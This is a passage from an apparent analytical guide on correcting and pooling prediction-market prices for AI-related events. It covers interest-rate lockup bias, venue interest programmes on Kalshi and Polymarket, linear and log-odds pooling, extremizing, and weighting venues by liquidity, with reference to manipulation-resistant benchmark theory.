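The band assumes that traders hold until settlement, but many don't. Someone who expects good news next month can buy at 45¢, sell at 50¢ and give up only a month's interest. Such trades can move the price within the band, so the price may be more informative than the band suggests.

It also assumes that everyone can earn the same return elsewhere. A trader who would otherwise buy shares with an expected return of 10% a year has a band of 27% to 60% at the same 45¢ price. The rates from near-certain contracts narrow this down only slightly, giving a band of 40% to 49% at 3.06% and 33% to 55% at 6.89%. An analyst also cannot look up the right rate each day. Before the US election of November 2024, the rates that Gebele and Matthes recovered tended to move with lending rates on Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, but this link weakened afterwards. The link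 with US Treasury yields was weak throughout.

Many AI contracts are bets on whether something will happen before a deadline. If such a contract pays YES holders as soon as the event happens, they may collect early, but NO holders must wait for the deadline. Suppose the three-year contract would pay YES holders after a year and a half on average. Their discount factor is then 0.943 instead of 0.889, and the upper limit falls from 50.6% to 47.7%. The lower limit stays at 38.1% because NO holders still wait three years.

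The formula uses one price for both sides and leaves out fees. An analyst can correct for both by replacing P in the upper limit with the ask plus the fee, and 1 − P in the lower limit with the full cost of buying NO. This widens the band at both ends.

### How large the bias is

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on more than 500,000 transactions from 1,787 markets that lasted over a month. Prices were reasonably calibrated near the end of a market but too close to 50% earlier on. According to Maresca, the data came from the exchange Intrade, and the bias with more than 100 days to go was between 4.7 and 10.9 percentage points at prices of 20¢ and 80¢.

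Interest at ordinary rates cannot explain a bias that large. At 4% a year, the far edge of the band is 0.9 points from a price of 80¢ when settlement is 100 days away, and 3.2 points when it is a year away. Either Intrade's traders required a return well above 4%, or much of the bias came from something else, such as the general tendency to overprice longshots. Delay may still have helped the bias persist, since Page and Clemen found that only a trader with a low discount rate could have profited from correcting it.

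Maresca tried to isolate the effect of delay by simulating a market and setting the true probability at 5% or 95%. Each session had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, with $10,000 each. Half had instructions to tolerate high risk and half medium risk. Each trader saw 200 random outcomes drawn using the true probability, which gave them good but slightly different information. They traded for ten rounds through an order book and then invested their remaining cash.

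Maresca ran 400 sessions, half with a contract that settled in four days and half with one that settled in two years. Over two years, cash could earn a guaranteed 8%, or an expected 20% at higher risk. At each horizon, half of the sessions also paid interest on contracts at the guaranteed rate.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of last price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
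| Share of wealth in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Bid–ask spread at the end | 1.3¢ | 2.7¢ | 2.3¢ |

The longer horizon added 0.72 percentage points to the average error, and paying interest removed about 83% of that increase. The horizon affected participation far more. Without interest, traders facing a two-year wait put only a sixth of their wealth into contracts. Paying interest restored most of the lost investment but did much less to narrow the spread.

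The accuracy result is weaker for an analyst who follows the usual advice and uses the midpoint. When Maresca repeated the comparison with final midpoints, the added error fell to 0.40 points and was not statistically significant. The reduction from interest was not significant either.

A simulation like this can show cause and effect. The traders had equally good information at both horizons, so the wait itself must have driven them away. In real markets, distant events are also harder to predict, which makes the two effects difficult to tell apart. However, the simulation cannot show how large the bias is among people trading their own money.

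The 0.72-point figure may also be too low for them. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model predicts a bias of about 6 points, because traders who could earn a guaranteed 8% elsewhere should pay at most 88¢ for a NO contract expected to pay 95¢ at settlement. That would leave YES at about 12¢. The simulated prices stayed much closer to the true probabilities, so some traders must have held NO contracts that offered less than the guaranteed return. Maresca argues that earlier work overstated the bias, but the language models may instead have given too little weight to the alternative investments.

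### Interest at each venue

Antweiler proposed that the market's operator invest traders' cash and pass on the return. Exchanges have since adopted a simpler version. Kalshi began paying 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions in October 2024. The rate was 3.25% in February 2026, according to Maresca. As of early December 2026, Kalshi lists it as 3.50% and warns that it can change at any time. Interest accrues daily on the value of the account at the last traded prices. To qualify, a user must be in the United States or its territories and keep an average balance of at least $250. Kalshi also advertises a 7% rate, but it applies only to perpetual futures, not to event contracts.

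A trader who could earn 4% elsewhere gives up about 0.5% a year at Kalshi, which pays 3.50%. For the three-year contract at 45¢, this interest narrows the band from 38–51% to about 44.2–45.7%. At the earlier rate of 3.25%, the trader gave up 0.75% a year and the band was 43.8–46.0%. These bands are slightly too narrow because interest is paid on the contract's current market value. If a contract bought at 50¢ drops to 25¢, the holder earns interest on only 25¢. Traders outside the United States earn no interest, so the full 38–51% band applies to them.

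As of March 2026, Polymarket offered a holding reward of 4.00% a year on only 13 events, including the 2028 presidential election, the 2026 midterms and a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, but none about AI. Unless Polymarket has since added an AI contract to the list, a trader who holds it forgoes the full interest on their money until it resolves. An analyst should check the list on the day of the quote.

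The programme may even have widened the band for other markets. A trader can hold both YES and NO in a rewarded market and earn 4% without betting on the outcome. Gebele and Matthes point out that this gives traders a better alternative to buying near-certain contracts elsewhere on Polymarket, though they don't yet see a clear effect in the data.

Because of these differences, no single correction works for every venue. In the earlier example, the invented AI quotes were 8¢ and 11¢ on Kalshi and 11¢ and 14¢ on Polymarket, and spread and fees alone gave bands of 7.5–11.7% and 10.5–14.6%. If the contract settles in a year, a net cost of 0.5% a year on Kalshi and 4% on Polymarket widens the bands to 7.0–11.7% and 6.9–15.2%. Most of the widening is at the lower end of Polymarket's band, which now contains all of Kalshi's. The apparent mild disagreement could therefore be entirely due to one exchange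 paying interest.

Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*, a post by the founder of a company that makes software for traders, gives a real example from sports. About nine months before settlement, the Seattle Seahawks' chance of winning the next Super Bowl was priced at 8.5% on Kalshi and 10.5% on Polymarket, which paid no interest on that market. At 4% annual interest, a price of 10.5¢ gives a band of 7.8% to 10.8%, which includes Kalshi's price. Lockup is therefore a plausible explanation, but Polymarket's order book was so thin that $30,000 would have bought every NO contract on offer, and a price in such a thin book can be wrong for many reasons.

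A market's structure can also reduce the cost of waiting. In some Polymarket events where only one of several outcomes can happen, traders can convert a set of NO contracts into cash and YES contracts. If the outcomes are A, B and C, NO on A and NO on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. This is the same payoff as $1 in cash plus a YES contract on C, and Polymarket lets the trader make that exchange and take the dollar immediately.

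The discount is smaller when the trader has to leave less money locked up. For an event with n outcomes, Gebele and Matthes show that the average price of NO on the n − 1 outcomes with almost no chance should be about 1 − (1 − D)/(n − 1), before fees. If D is 0.96, NO on a near-impossible yes-or-no event should cost about 96¢. In a market on which of five AI labs will lead a ranking, NO on the four labs with almost no chance should cost about 99¢ each. Polymarket prices followed this pattern. They were closer to $1 in convertible markets, and generally closest in those with the most outcomes. An analyst who applied a yes-or-no correction to a convertible market would push the low prices down too far.

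Gebele and Matthes also found that near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 on Kalshi than in Polymarket's non-convertible markets, as one would expect from interest on positions. But the exchanges differ in many other ways, including their users and settlement rules, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of interest.

Among the venues without real money, Metaculus needs no correction, but it is less clear whether Manifold does. Manifold users cannot earn dollar interest on mana, but mana staked on a question that closes in 2030 cannot be used for other bets in the meantime. Successful traders could therefore have the same reason to avoid long questions as traders on a real-money exchange, but there is no published interest rate for estimating the effect.

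### When a dollar's worth depends on the outcome

So far we have assumed that a dollar at settlement is worth the same whichever side wins. That is reasonable for a bet on a football game, but less so for a contract on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If such AI made most goods very cheap, an extra dollar might matter little to the winner. If it led to a catastrophe, the winner might never be able to spend the money.

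Interest rates could have a similar effect. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies racing to build data centres want to borrow more, so rates could rise sharply as transformative AI approached. A dollar paid later would then be worth less today. A trader who bought YES would also miss the chance to own shares in AI companies, which might multiply in value in the same scenarios where YES pays.

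Write D_Y for today's value of a dollar paid if the event happens and D_N for a dollar paid if it does not. Leaving other investments aside, a trader is indifferent between the two sides when a dollar spent on either brings the same expected value, which happens when

P/(1 − P) = q/(1 − q) × D_Y/D_N.

The price equals the trader's belief only if a dollar is worth the same to the trader whether or not the event happens. If the trader believes the probability is 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. If the trader also values a dollar half as much when the event happens, the price reflects odds of 1 to 8, which is 11¢. The price understates the probability whenever a dollar is worth less if the event happens than if it doesn't. In the extreme case of a contract on human extinction, a dollar is worth nothing if the event happens, so YES should be worth nothing however likely extinction is.

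Some traders, such as workers insuring against losing their jobs, have reason to value a dollar more if the event happens. Money might also buy far more once AI can do most work. These effects push the price up and could outweigh those that push it down, though people usually assume that payouts in a transformed world are worth less.

The size of the effect is unknown because no market price isolates it. Near-certain contracts, such as those on the Earth being round or inflation staying below 8%, pay out in ordinary years, so the discount rates inferred from them measure the value of a dollar in such years. No contract on transformative AI has paid out, and traders probably disagree about what a dollar would be worth if one did. An exchange could list the same question twice, with one contract paying in dollars and the other in shares of a stock index fund. A difference between the two prices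 would show how traders expect the stock market to perform in each outcome, but not how much they would value money in general.

The effect should also depend on which event the contract covers. If OpenAI announced AGI tomorrow, a dollar would probably buy about the same the day after, so the effect should be smaller for a contract on the announcement than for one on whether AI will double the growth rate of the economy.

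Lockup keeps the YES price of a low-priced AI contract too high by discouraging NO buyers, while a payout that would be worth less in the YES outcome than in the NO outcome keeps it too low by discouraging YES buyers. An analyst can estimate the effect of lockup from the venue's interest terms, but can only assume how much a dollar would be worth in the YES outcome. At a price of 10¢, a dollar worth half as much in that outcome would imply a probability of 18%, and a dollar worth a quarter more would imply 8%. With no evidence to choose between such values, it is better to publish them as a separate sensitivity check than to build one into the main estimate.

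## Choosing a formula for pooling the probabilities

After reading and correcting each price, the analyst has a short list of probabilities for the same event and needs a formula to combine them into one.

### Three ways to average

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities, Σwᵢpᵢ, with weights that add up to 1. The log-odds pool averages the log odds instead,

logit(P) = Σwᵢ · logit(pᵢ),

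and converts the result back into a probability. With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of the odds: multiply the n odds together and take the nth root. The median is the middle quote, or the average of the middle two if the number of quotes is even, so with two venues it equals the equally weighted linear pool.

| Quotes | Linear pool | Log-odds pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 45% | 44.9% | 45% |
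| 5% and 13% | 9% | 8.1% | 9% |
| 1% and 20% | 10.5% | 4.8% | 10.5% |
| 1%, 20% and 22% | 14.3% | 8.2% | 20% |

The linear and log-odds pools give nearly the same result for 40% and 50%, and they differ by less than a percentage point for the June 2026 AGI quotes of 5% and 13%. For 1% and 20%, the linear pool is 10.5%, while the log-odds pool is less than half that, about 4.8%. The log-odds pool is the square root of the product of the odds. Here the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 4, their product is 1 to 396, and the square root is about 1 to 20.

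One quote near zero can dominate the log-odds pool. If the venue at 1% drops to 0.1% while the other stays at 20%, the log-odds pool falls from 4.8% to 1.6%, and at 0.01% it falls to 0.5%. The linear pool stays at about 10% throughout. Even with three venues at 20% and one at 0.1%, the log-odds pool is 5.9%. A quote of exactly zero makes the pool zero, whatever the other quotes are.

The log-odds pool's sensitivity to low quotes is useful when a forecaster with inside information moves from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. That forecaster has learned a lot, but the linear pool barely changes. On an exchange, very low prices carry little information about distent events, because traders who buy NO have their money locked up until the market resolves, which discourages them from buying. The difference between 1¢ and 5¢ may therefore have little to do with the event. An analyst who uses the log-odds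 pool should set a floor, such as 1%, raise any lower quote to it, and check how much the answer changes with a different floor.

### What each formula preserves

The log-odds pool gives the same probability whether Bayesian updating happens before or after pooling. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and in 1984 Genest characterised the formulas that have it. Suppose two venues quote 10% and 30%, and then news arrives that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the news triples the odds. If each venue updates first, the quotes become 25% and 56.25%, and their log-odds pool is 39.6%. Pooling the original quotes gives 17.9%, and tripling those odds also gives 39.6%. With the linear pool, updating first gives 40.6% and pooling first gives 42.9%.

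The property is less attractive if the news also reveals which venue was better informed. Suppose the news had a 60% chance of appearing if the event is coming and a 20% chance otherwise. The venue at 30% implied a 32% chance of seeing this news, and the venue at 10% implied a 24% chance. Bayes' rule therefore shifts the weights from 50–50 to 57–43 in favour of the venue at 30%. With those weights, the linear pool of the updated quotes is 42.9%, the same as pooling first and then updating. The linear pool is therefore also consistent if its weights are updated with the news.

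Something similar happens inside a market, because traders who anticipated the news gain money and so have more influence on the price. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) analyses a simple betting scheme in which participants reinvest their winnings. The average forecast, weighted by stakes, then matches what Bayes' rule would give someone unsure which participant to believe.

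The linear pool gives the same probability for a merged outcome whether the outcomes are merged before or after pooling, but the log-odds pool can give different ones. Suppose one venue gives OpenAI a 60% chance of leading a ranking, Google 10% and all other labs 30%, while a second gives OpenAI 10%, Google 60% and the others 30%. Both venues put the chance of "OpenAI or Google" at 70%. The linear pool gives each company 35%, which preserves the 70% total. The three-outcome equivalent of the log-odds pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to 100%. This gives each company 31% and the others 38%, so the chance of OpenAI or Google falls to 62%. An analyst who uses the log-odds pool should therefore merge the outcomes at each venue before pooling.

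The two pools also suit different scoring rules. If two markets quote 10% and 50%, an analyst who picked one quote at random would have an expected Brier score of 0.53 if the event happened and 0.13 if it didn't. Publishing the linear pool, 30%, improves both scores by 0.04, and no other number guarantees as large an improvement. The log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Under that score, the log-odds pool, 25%, guarantees the largest improvement.

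### Extremizing

Both pools always give a number between the lowest and highest quotes, which is wrong if the sources hold independent evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the event is coming. Each reports odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Someone who had both pieces would reach 16 to 1, or 94%. Extremizing pushes the pooled probability outward to allow for this:

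logit(P) = b + γ(m − b).

Here m is the average of the sources' log odds, b is the log odds of the base rate (the probability before anyone looked at the evidence), and γ is the extremizing factor. A γ of 1 leaves the log-odds pool unchanged. In the example, b is 0 and γ is 2. With k independent sources, γ would be k.

Many forecasters set b to zero, which pushes every estimate away from 50%. For an unlikely event, this can move the estimate in the wrong direction. If the base rate is 10% and two independent sources each report 20%, both have found evidence in favour of the event, and the correct answer is 36%. Extremizing away from 50% with the same factor gives 5.9%.

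Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, simulated pairs of sources with a known relationship and measured how many bits of log score per question each formula lost compared with the correct probability. When each source described a different reading of an ambiguous question and nobody knew which reading applied, the linear pool was exact, the log-odds pool lost 0.002 bits, and multiplying the odds (extremizing by 2) lost 0.085. When the sources held independent evidence about the same event, multiplying the odds was exact, the log-odds pool lost 0.070 bits, and the linear pool lost 0.089. In these simulations, the choice between the linear and log-odds pools mattered far less than whether the evidence was independent.

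Even independent evidence doesn't always call for extremizing. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who share a prior and watch different tosses of the same coin. If each sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at about 70%, and so would someone who had seen all 200. The extra tosses give a more precise estimate of the coin's bias but don't make the next toss more predictable. Past records of how often AI companies meet their launch dates are evidence of this kind, so two analysts who studied different records and both reached 70% shouldn't become more confident by comparing notes, though they should if each had a separate tip about one company's launch date.

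In 2010 the statisticians Ranjan and Gneiting gave a more general reason to extremize the linear pool. They proved that if several sources are each calibrated but sometimes disagree, their linear pool is too close to the base rate. A short calculation shows why for two sources. For a calibrated source, the covariance between its quotes and the outcomes equals the variance of its quotes. Averaging two such sources keeps the average covariance but reduces the variance, because disagreements partly cancel. A regression of outcomes on the average quote, a, therefore has a slope of

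1 + E[(p₁ − p₂)²] / (4 · Var(a)).

The slope is above 1 whenever the sources disagree, so events happen more often than a high average implies and less often than a low average implies. The formula also implies that the average needs little correction if the sources rarely differ by much.

In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) study how far to extremize when nobody knows how the sources' evidence overlaps. They assume that each source adds less information the more the others have already contributed. This rules out cases where two experts each see one random bit and the event depends on whether the bits differ. Each expert alone can only answer 50%, although together they know the outcome.

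They then look for the method with the best worst-case guarantee. Someone with all the evidence would reduce squared error compared with answering the base rate, and the table shows what share of that reduction each method guarantees.

| Number of sources | One source at random | Linear pool | Linear pool, extremized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 70.6% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 33.6% | 41.2% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 24.8% | 31.4% |

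The recommended extremizing factor approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of sources grows. It protects against the worst case under broad assumptions, so it isn't an estimate of the right factor for any particular group. Neyman and Roughgarden also show that pooling requires no extremizing when sources have identical evidence and a lot when their evidence is independent, so no single factor can work well in both cases.

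*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reaches a milder conclusion. In its model, the sources have partly overlapping information. If they differ in how much they know, moving their average slightly further from 50% is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. This supports a factor slightly above 1 but does not determine its exact size.

### Evidence from human forecasters

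*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a one-parameter extremizing formula on forecasts by more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events. The formula beat several widely used alternatives. Averaging log odds without extremizing also beat the mean and the median of the probabilities. Critics object that the best extremizing factor could be identified only in hindsight, and that luck could have greatly affected results from only 69 events.

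Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, recalibrated each person's forecasts before averaging their log odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% compared with a simple average and gave better answers on 86% of the problems. Much of that gain may come from the recalibration, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of averaging log odds.

Metaculus provides a larger test. The table compares formulas on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, with more weight on recent forecasts. Lower scores are better.

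| Formula | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Linear pool, extremized by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Log-odds pool, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Log-odds pool, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Log-odds pool, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

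The log-odds pool beats the linear pool, but it also usually gives more extreme probabilities, and the Metaculus crowd was underconfident for much of this period. Making the probabilities moderately more extreme therefore improved the scores, but making them much more extreme did not. In a similar comparison on 847 Metaculus questions, extremizing the log-odds pool by a factor of 2.5 worsened its log score from 0.370 to 0.386. When each pool uses its own best extremizing factor, the gap in Brier score between them shrinks from 0.006 to 0.001. The data are therefore much stronger evidence for making forecasts moderately more extreme than for averaging in log odds.

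The case for extremizing weakens over time. By Metaculus's measure, the crowd was 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% afterwards, so a factor fitted to the early years would have extremized later forecasts too much. In one check, a factor refitted continually on the previous 100 questions did about as well over the next 200 or so as the median and the plain log-odds pool. The best row in the table also relies on a figure no forecaster could have known, because 36% is the share of these same questions that resolved YES. Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem covers averages of the forecasts themselves, so applying its factor to log odds goes beyond what they proved.

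Weighting made a bigger difference than the choice of average. The log-odds pool without extra weight on recent forecasts scored 0.130, worse than the linear pool with that weight.

### From people to venues

A typical Metaculus question in this test had about 80 forecasters, while an AI question may have three or four venues, each already combining many people's views. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) compared ways of combining forecasts from geopolitical tournaments. It found that simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduced bias and drew out information scattered among participants. Extremizing an average of individual forecasts makes up for information that averaging fails to combine, but a market price has already combined some of that information.

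Information also spreads between venues. A trader on Kalshi can look up the Polymarket price before placing an order, and a Metaculus forecaster can look up both. Arbitrage carries information from one exchange to the other even if most traders never check. If both exchanges move from 10% to 15%, traders on each may have found new information separately, or one trader may have found it and the other exchange's price followed.

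Automated traders add to the overlap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the founder of one AI forecasting firm reports beating both Kalshi and Polymarket, so the same system's forecasts can influence both prices. Different firms' systems may not be independent either, because most build on a few leading language models and read the same websites. Alexander asked systems from two firms, FutureSearch and Preseen, for the chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. Their forecasts were 7% and 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5–10%. One question isn't enough to establish how closely such systems agree in general, and good forecasters should often agree anyway. But if one of these systems traded on Kalshi and the other on Polymarket, matching prices would be weak evidence that two crowds had independently reached the same view.

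Overlap reduces the benefit of averaging as well. Suppose each of n venues has a typical error of σ and any two venues' errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ · √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n).

The table uses a typical error of 5 percentage points. Its last column shows how many independent venues would give the same accuracy as four correlated ones, calculated as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) with n = 4.

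| Correlation | Average of two venues | Average of four venues | Average of unlimited venues | Four venues are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 points | 2.5 points | 0 points | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 points | 4.0 points | 3.5 points | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.7 points | 4.6 points | 4.5 points | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 4.9 points | 4.8 points | 4.7 points | 1.1 |

Pooling four venues would halve the error if their errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, pooling reduces the error by only 8%, and adding more venues hardly helps. The correlation for AI questions is unknown, but the links between venues suggest that it is high.

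The expression in the last column, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), is also the correct extremizing factor γ in a simple model where each venue's log odds are the sum of a shared signal and a private one, both normally distributed. Here ρ is the correlation between venues' log odds among questions with the same outcome. For four venues with a correlation of 0.9, γ is 1.08. This factor changes a pooled estimate of 13% to 11.4% when pushing away from 50%, and to 14.0% when pushing away from a base rate of 5%. The adjustment is small, and its direction depends on the base rate.

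Ranjan and Gneiting's argument leads to a similar answer. If two calibrated venues typically differ by 3 points and their average has a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, the slope of outcomes on the average is 1.004, so the average needs almost no correction. Across a set of low-priced AI contracts, the standard deviation might be only 10 points. If the venues also differed by 8 points on every contract, as much as they did on AGI in June 2026, the slope would be 1.16. But that calculation assumes both venues are calibrated, which is doubtful when they persistently disagree by that much.

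When sources share some of their information, the right adjustment also changes from question to question. Tammet and colleagues gave each of two sources one shared and one private observation, and even with the best factor, about 1.2, a loss of 0.044 bits remained. For example, suppose a shared clue is right 80% of the time and each private clue 75% of the time. If the shared clue points to NO and both private clues point to YES, each source reports 43%. Someone with all three clues would count the shared clue only once and say 69%. Pushing 43% away from 50% makes the estimate worse because it moves it further from 69%.

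Assuming independence without evidence can cause a much larger error than choosing the wrong average. For the AGI quotes of 5% and 13%, the two averages are 9% and 8.1%. Treating the exchanges as fully independent gives 0.8% if the base rate is 50% and 28% if it is 2%. Nobody has a reliable base rate for an announcement that has never happened.

The best justification for extremizing venue prices would be a record of similar questions on which the pooled price was consistently too close to the base rate. The analyst should fit the extremizing factor on earlier questions and test it on later ones. If the analyst has already corrected each venue's price for the same tendency, for example with Le's slopes, extremizing would correct it twice. Without a record of similar questions, the analyst would need a defensible base rate and good reason to think that the venues' participants hold separate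 evidence and haven't seen each other's prices. A company's confidential staff forecast and a public market might qualify, but Kalshi and Polymarket don't.

AI questions don't yet have a long enough record, so a factor of 1 is the sensible default. The log-odds pool with a floor is a reasonable main formula, though the evidence that it outperforms the linear pool is modest. When a quote is below about 5%, the analyst should publish the results of both pools, because one can then be twice the other.

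## Weighting venues by liquidity and volume

Both pools need a weight for each venue. Equal weights give a contract that trades every minute the same influence as one that hasn't traded for a week. One possible remedy is to give more weight to the venue with more money in it.

Suppose a YES contract is worth 10¢ but trades at 15¢. If a trader can sell 10,000 contracts near that price, correcting the error earns about $500 on average, which may be enough to pay for some research. If there are buyers for only 200 contracts, the trader earns about $10, and the error may last. Depth also makes a price more expensive to distort, because a manipulator has to trade against every offer along the way. An AI company that wanted headlines about rising odds of AGI could move a thin contract for much less money than a deep one.

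### Four measures of liquidity

An analyst can weight venues by volume, open interest, depth or spread. For volume, open interest and depth, a venue's weight is its share of the total across venues. A narrow spread indicates a liquid market, so the spread weight is the venue's share of the total of 1/spread. The table shows all four weightings for two invented venues that quote 6% and 14% for the same event.

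| Measure | Venue A (6%) | Venue B (14%) | Weight on A | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | – | – | 50% | 9.3% |
| Volume over 24 hours | 20,000 contracts | 5,000 contracts | 80% | 7.1% |
| Open interest | 50,000 contracts | 150,000 contracts | 25% | 11.4% |
| Depth (cost of a 5¢ move) | $2,000 | $3,000 | 40% | 10.1% |
| Spread | 1¢ | 2¢ | 67% | 8.0% |

The estimate ranges from 7.1% to 11.4%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 10% and the log-odds pool gives 9.3%, a much smaller gap.

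Volume, open interest, spread and depth disagree because they measure different things. Volume shows recent activity, but a few traders can produce a lot of it by passing the same contracts back and forth. Open interest includes positions that people bought a year ago and may have forgotten. The spread shows the cost of a very small trade, while depth shows how much trading it takes to move the price. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Volume* reports that contracts with a face value of $114.8 billion changed hands on Kalshi in the 30 days to 18 November 2026, while open interest was $1.3 billion.

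### Bellwether's pooled average

Bellwether, a project by Andrew Hall and Elliot Paschal at Stanford, tracks political contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi. Bellwether's *How We Built a Trustworthy Price* explains how it combines the two exchanges into one number for journalists. It puts all trades from both into a single list and calculates a volume-weighted average price (VWAP):

VWAP = Σ(price × size) / Σ(size).

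In Bellwether's example, 40,000 contracts trade on Polymarket at about 58¢ and 5,000 on Kalshi at about 35¢. The volume-weighted average price (VWAP) is 55.4%, compared with 46.5% for a simple average of the two exchanges. This equals a linear pool that gives Polymarket a weight of 89% and Kalshi 11%.

The list normally covers the last six hours. If it has fewer than ten trades, Bellwether extends the window to 12 hours and then to 24. If nobody has traded for 24 hours, it shows the last available average and labels it stale. Many AI contracts would probably often be labeled stale, since the typical Kalshi contract rarely trades. All ten trades can also come from one exchange, and then the other has no influence on the average.

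Bellwether describes weighting each trade by its dollar size, but its formula weights by the number of contracts. Contracts are the better choice because dollar weights favor higher-priced trades on both the YES and NO sides, which pushes the total above 100%. In the example, dollar weights give 56.4% for YES and 45.7% for NO, a total of about 102%.

Pooling makes the price harder to distort. If someone buys another 15,000 contracts on Kalshi at 70¢, the pooled VWAP rises from 55.4% to 59.1%, while a simple average of the two exchanges' own VWAPs rises from 46.5% to 59.6%. But a large enough purchase on one exchange can still distort the pooled price, because it also increases that exchange's weight. The manipulator doesn't have to trade on both, contrary to what Bellwether suggests.

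Averaging over time also discourages last-minute attempts to push the price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines Polymarket's switch in August 2026 from settling short-term cryptocurrency price contracts on a single price to settling them on a 60-second average. A push in the last ten seconds then moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. In five-minute Bitcoin contracts, the usual surge of orders in those ten seconds shrank by more than half, and the remaining orders no longer moved the market price of Bitcoin. This average gives every moment equal weight, so the result supports averaging over time but is not evidence for or against weighting by volume.

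Bellwether also publishes a robustness score. For each exchange, it simulates larger and larger orders against the current order book until the price moves by 5¢, and records the cost. The score is the lower of the two costs, because a manipulator who wants a misleading headline needs to move the price only on the cheaper exchange. The score doesn't measure how recent the price is, so a price from a deep order book can be hours old without being labeled "fragile".

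A fixed move of 5¢ is a poor standard for AI contracts because it doubles a price of 5¢ but raises a price of 50¢ by only a tenth. The cost of the move also depends on the starting price. If 10,000 contracts are on offer, spread evenly over the 5¢ range, buying them all costs about $750 from a starting price of 5¢ and $5,250 from 50¢. But if the starting price was right, the buyer expects to lose about $250 either way, because the contracts are still worth most of what the buyer paid. The score measures the cash a manipulator needs, which can be far more than the manipulator expects to lose.

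### What the benchmark theory proves

Bellwether bases its choice of a VWAP on *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021), which studies financial benchmarks such as LIBOR, an interest rate that banks manipulated for years. A benchmark administrator wants to estimate fair market value from trades, but some of the traders profit if the estimate is wrong. The working-paper version shows that if the administrator cannot detect or deter traders who split up their orders, the VWAP is the best unbiased estimate among weighted averages.

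If nine honest trades of 100 contracts each take place at 10¢ and a manipulator buys 100 contracts at 20¢, an average that counts every trade equally is 11¢. Splitting the manipulator's order into 100 one-contract trades raises that average to 19.2¢, but the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) stays at 11¢ because the order's total size hasn't changed. If a rule gave large trades more than proportional weight, colluding traders could gain by merging their orders. The published paper also shows that only one weighted average is robust to a certain form of collusion.

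The theorem concerns market value, not whether the event will happen, so if every trader overestimates the chance of AGI, even an ideal benchmark will reproduce the overestimate. The theory also assumes that trades are evidence about a single fair value. Polymarket and Kalshi have different traders and interest terms, so a gap between their prices may not be noise around one value, and the theorem does not imply that the busier exchange is closer to the truth.

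Other models of manipulation favour other formulas. Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *From Means to Medians*, notes that Duffie and Dworczak's manipulator chooses only how much to trade, at a common distorted price and at a cost proportional to volume. In Hernando-Veciana's model, the manipulator chooses how far to distort each price. If the main cost is a fixed charge for each price distorted, the median is the hardest benchmark to manipulate. If there is no fixed charge and larger distortions become increasingly expensive, the hardest is a mean that weights each price by its marginal cost of manipulation. This second case suggests weighting venues by depth instead of volume. The paper studies only resistance to manipulation, not statistical precision.

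Jarrow and Li (2022) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Duffie and Dworczak. They model a large trader who trades both an asset and contracts on an index of its price. Weighting the index by volume encourages manipulation, partly because the trader's own volume changes the weights, while weighting it equally discourages manipulation. The theory therefore gives no general reason to prefer volume weights, even for an analyst who cares only about manipulation.

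### Whether liquid markets are more accurate

If traders profit from correcting prices in deep markets, those prices should be more accurate. *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Tetlock, 2008) tested this on TradeSports, an exchange for contracts on sports and financial events. A program recorded order books about every 30 minutes from March 2003 to October 2006. Tetlock kept contracts on one-day events, such as a baseball game or the day's change in the Dow Jones index, sorted them by spread, depth and volume, and compared their bid-ask midpoints with the outcomes.

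The more liquid contracts were no better calibrated. Longshots were overpriced relative to favourites at nearly every level of liquidity, and in sports the bias was slightly larger in the more liquid contracts. Among financial contracts, the results depended on the measure of liquidity. The deepest contracts had almost no bias, but those with spreads under one point had a bias of 5 or 6 points.

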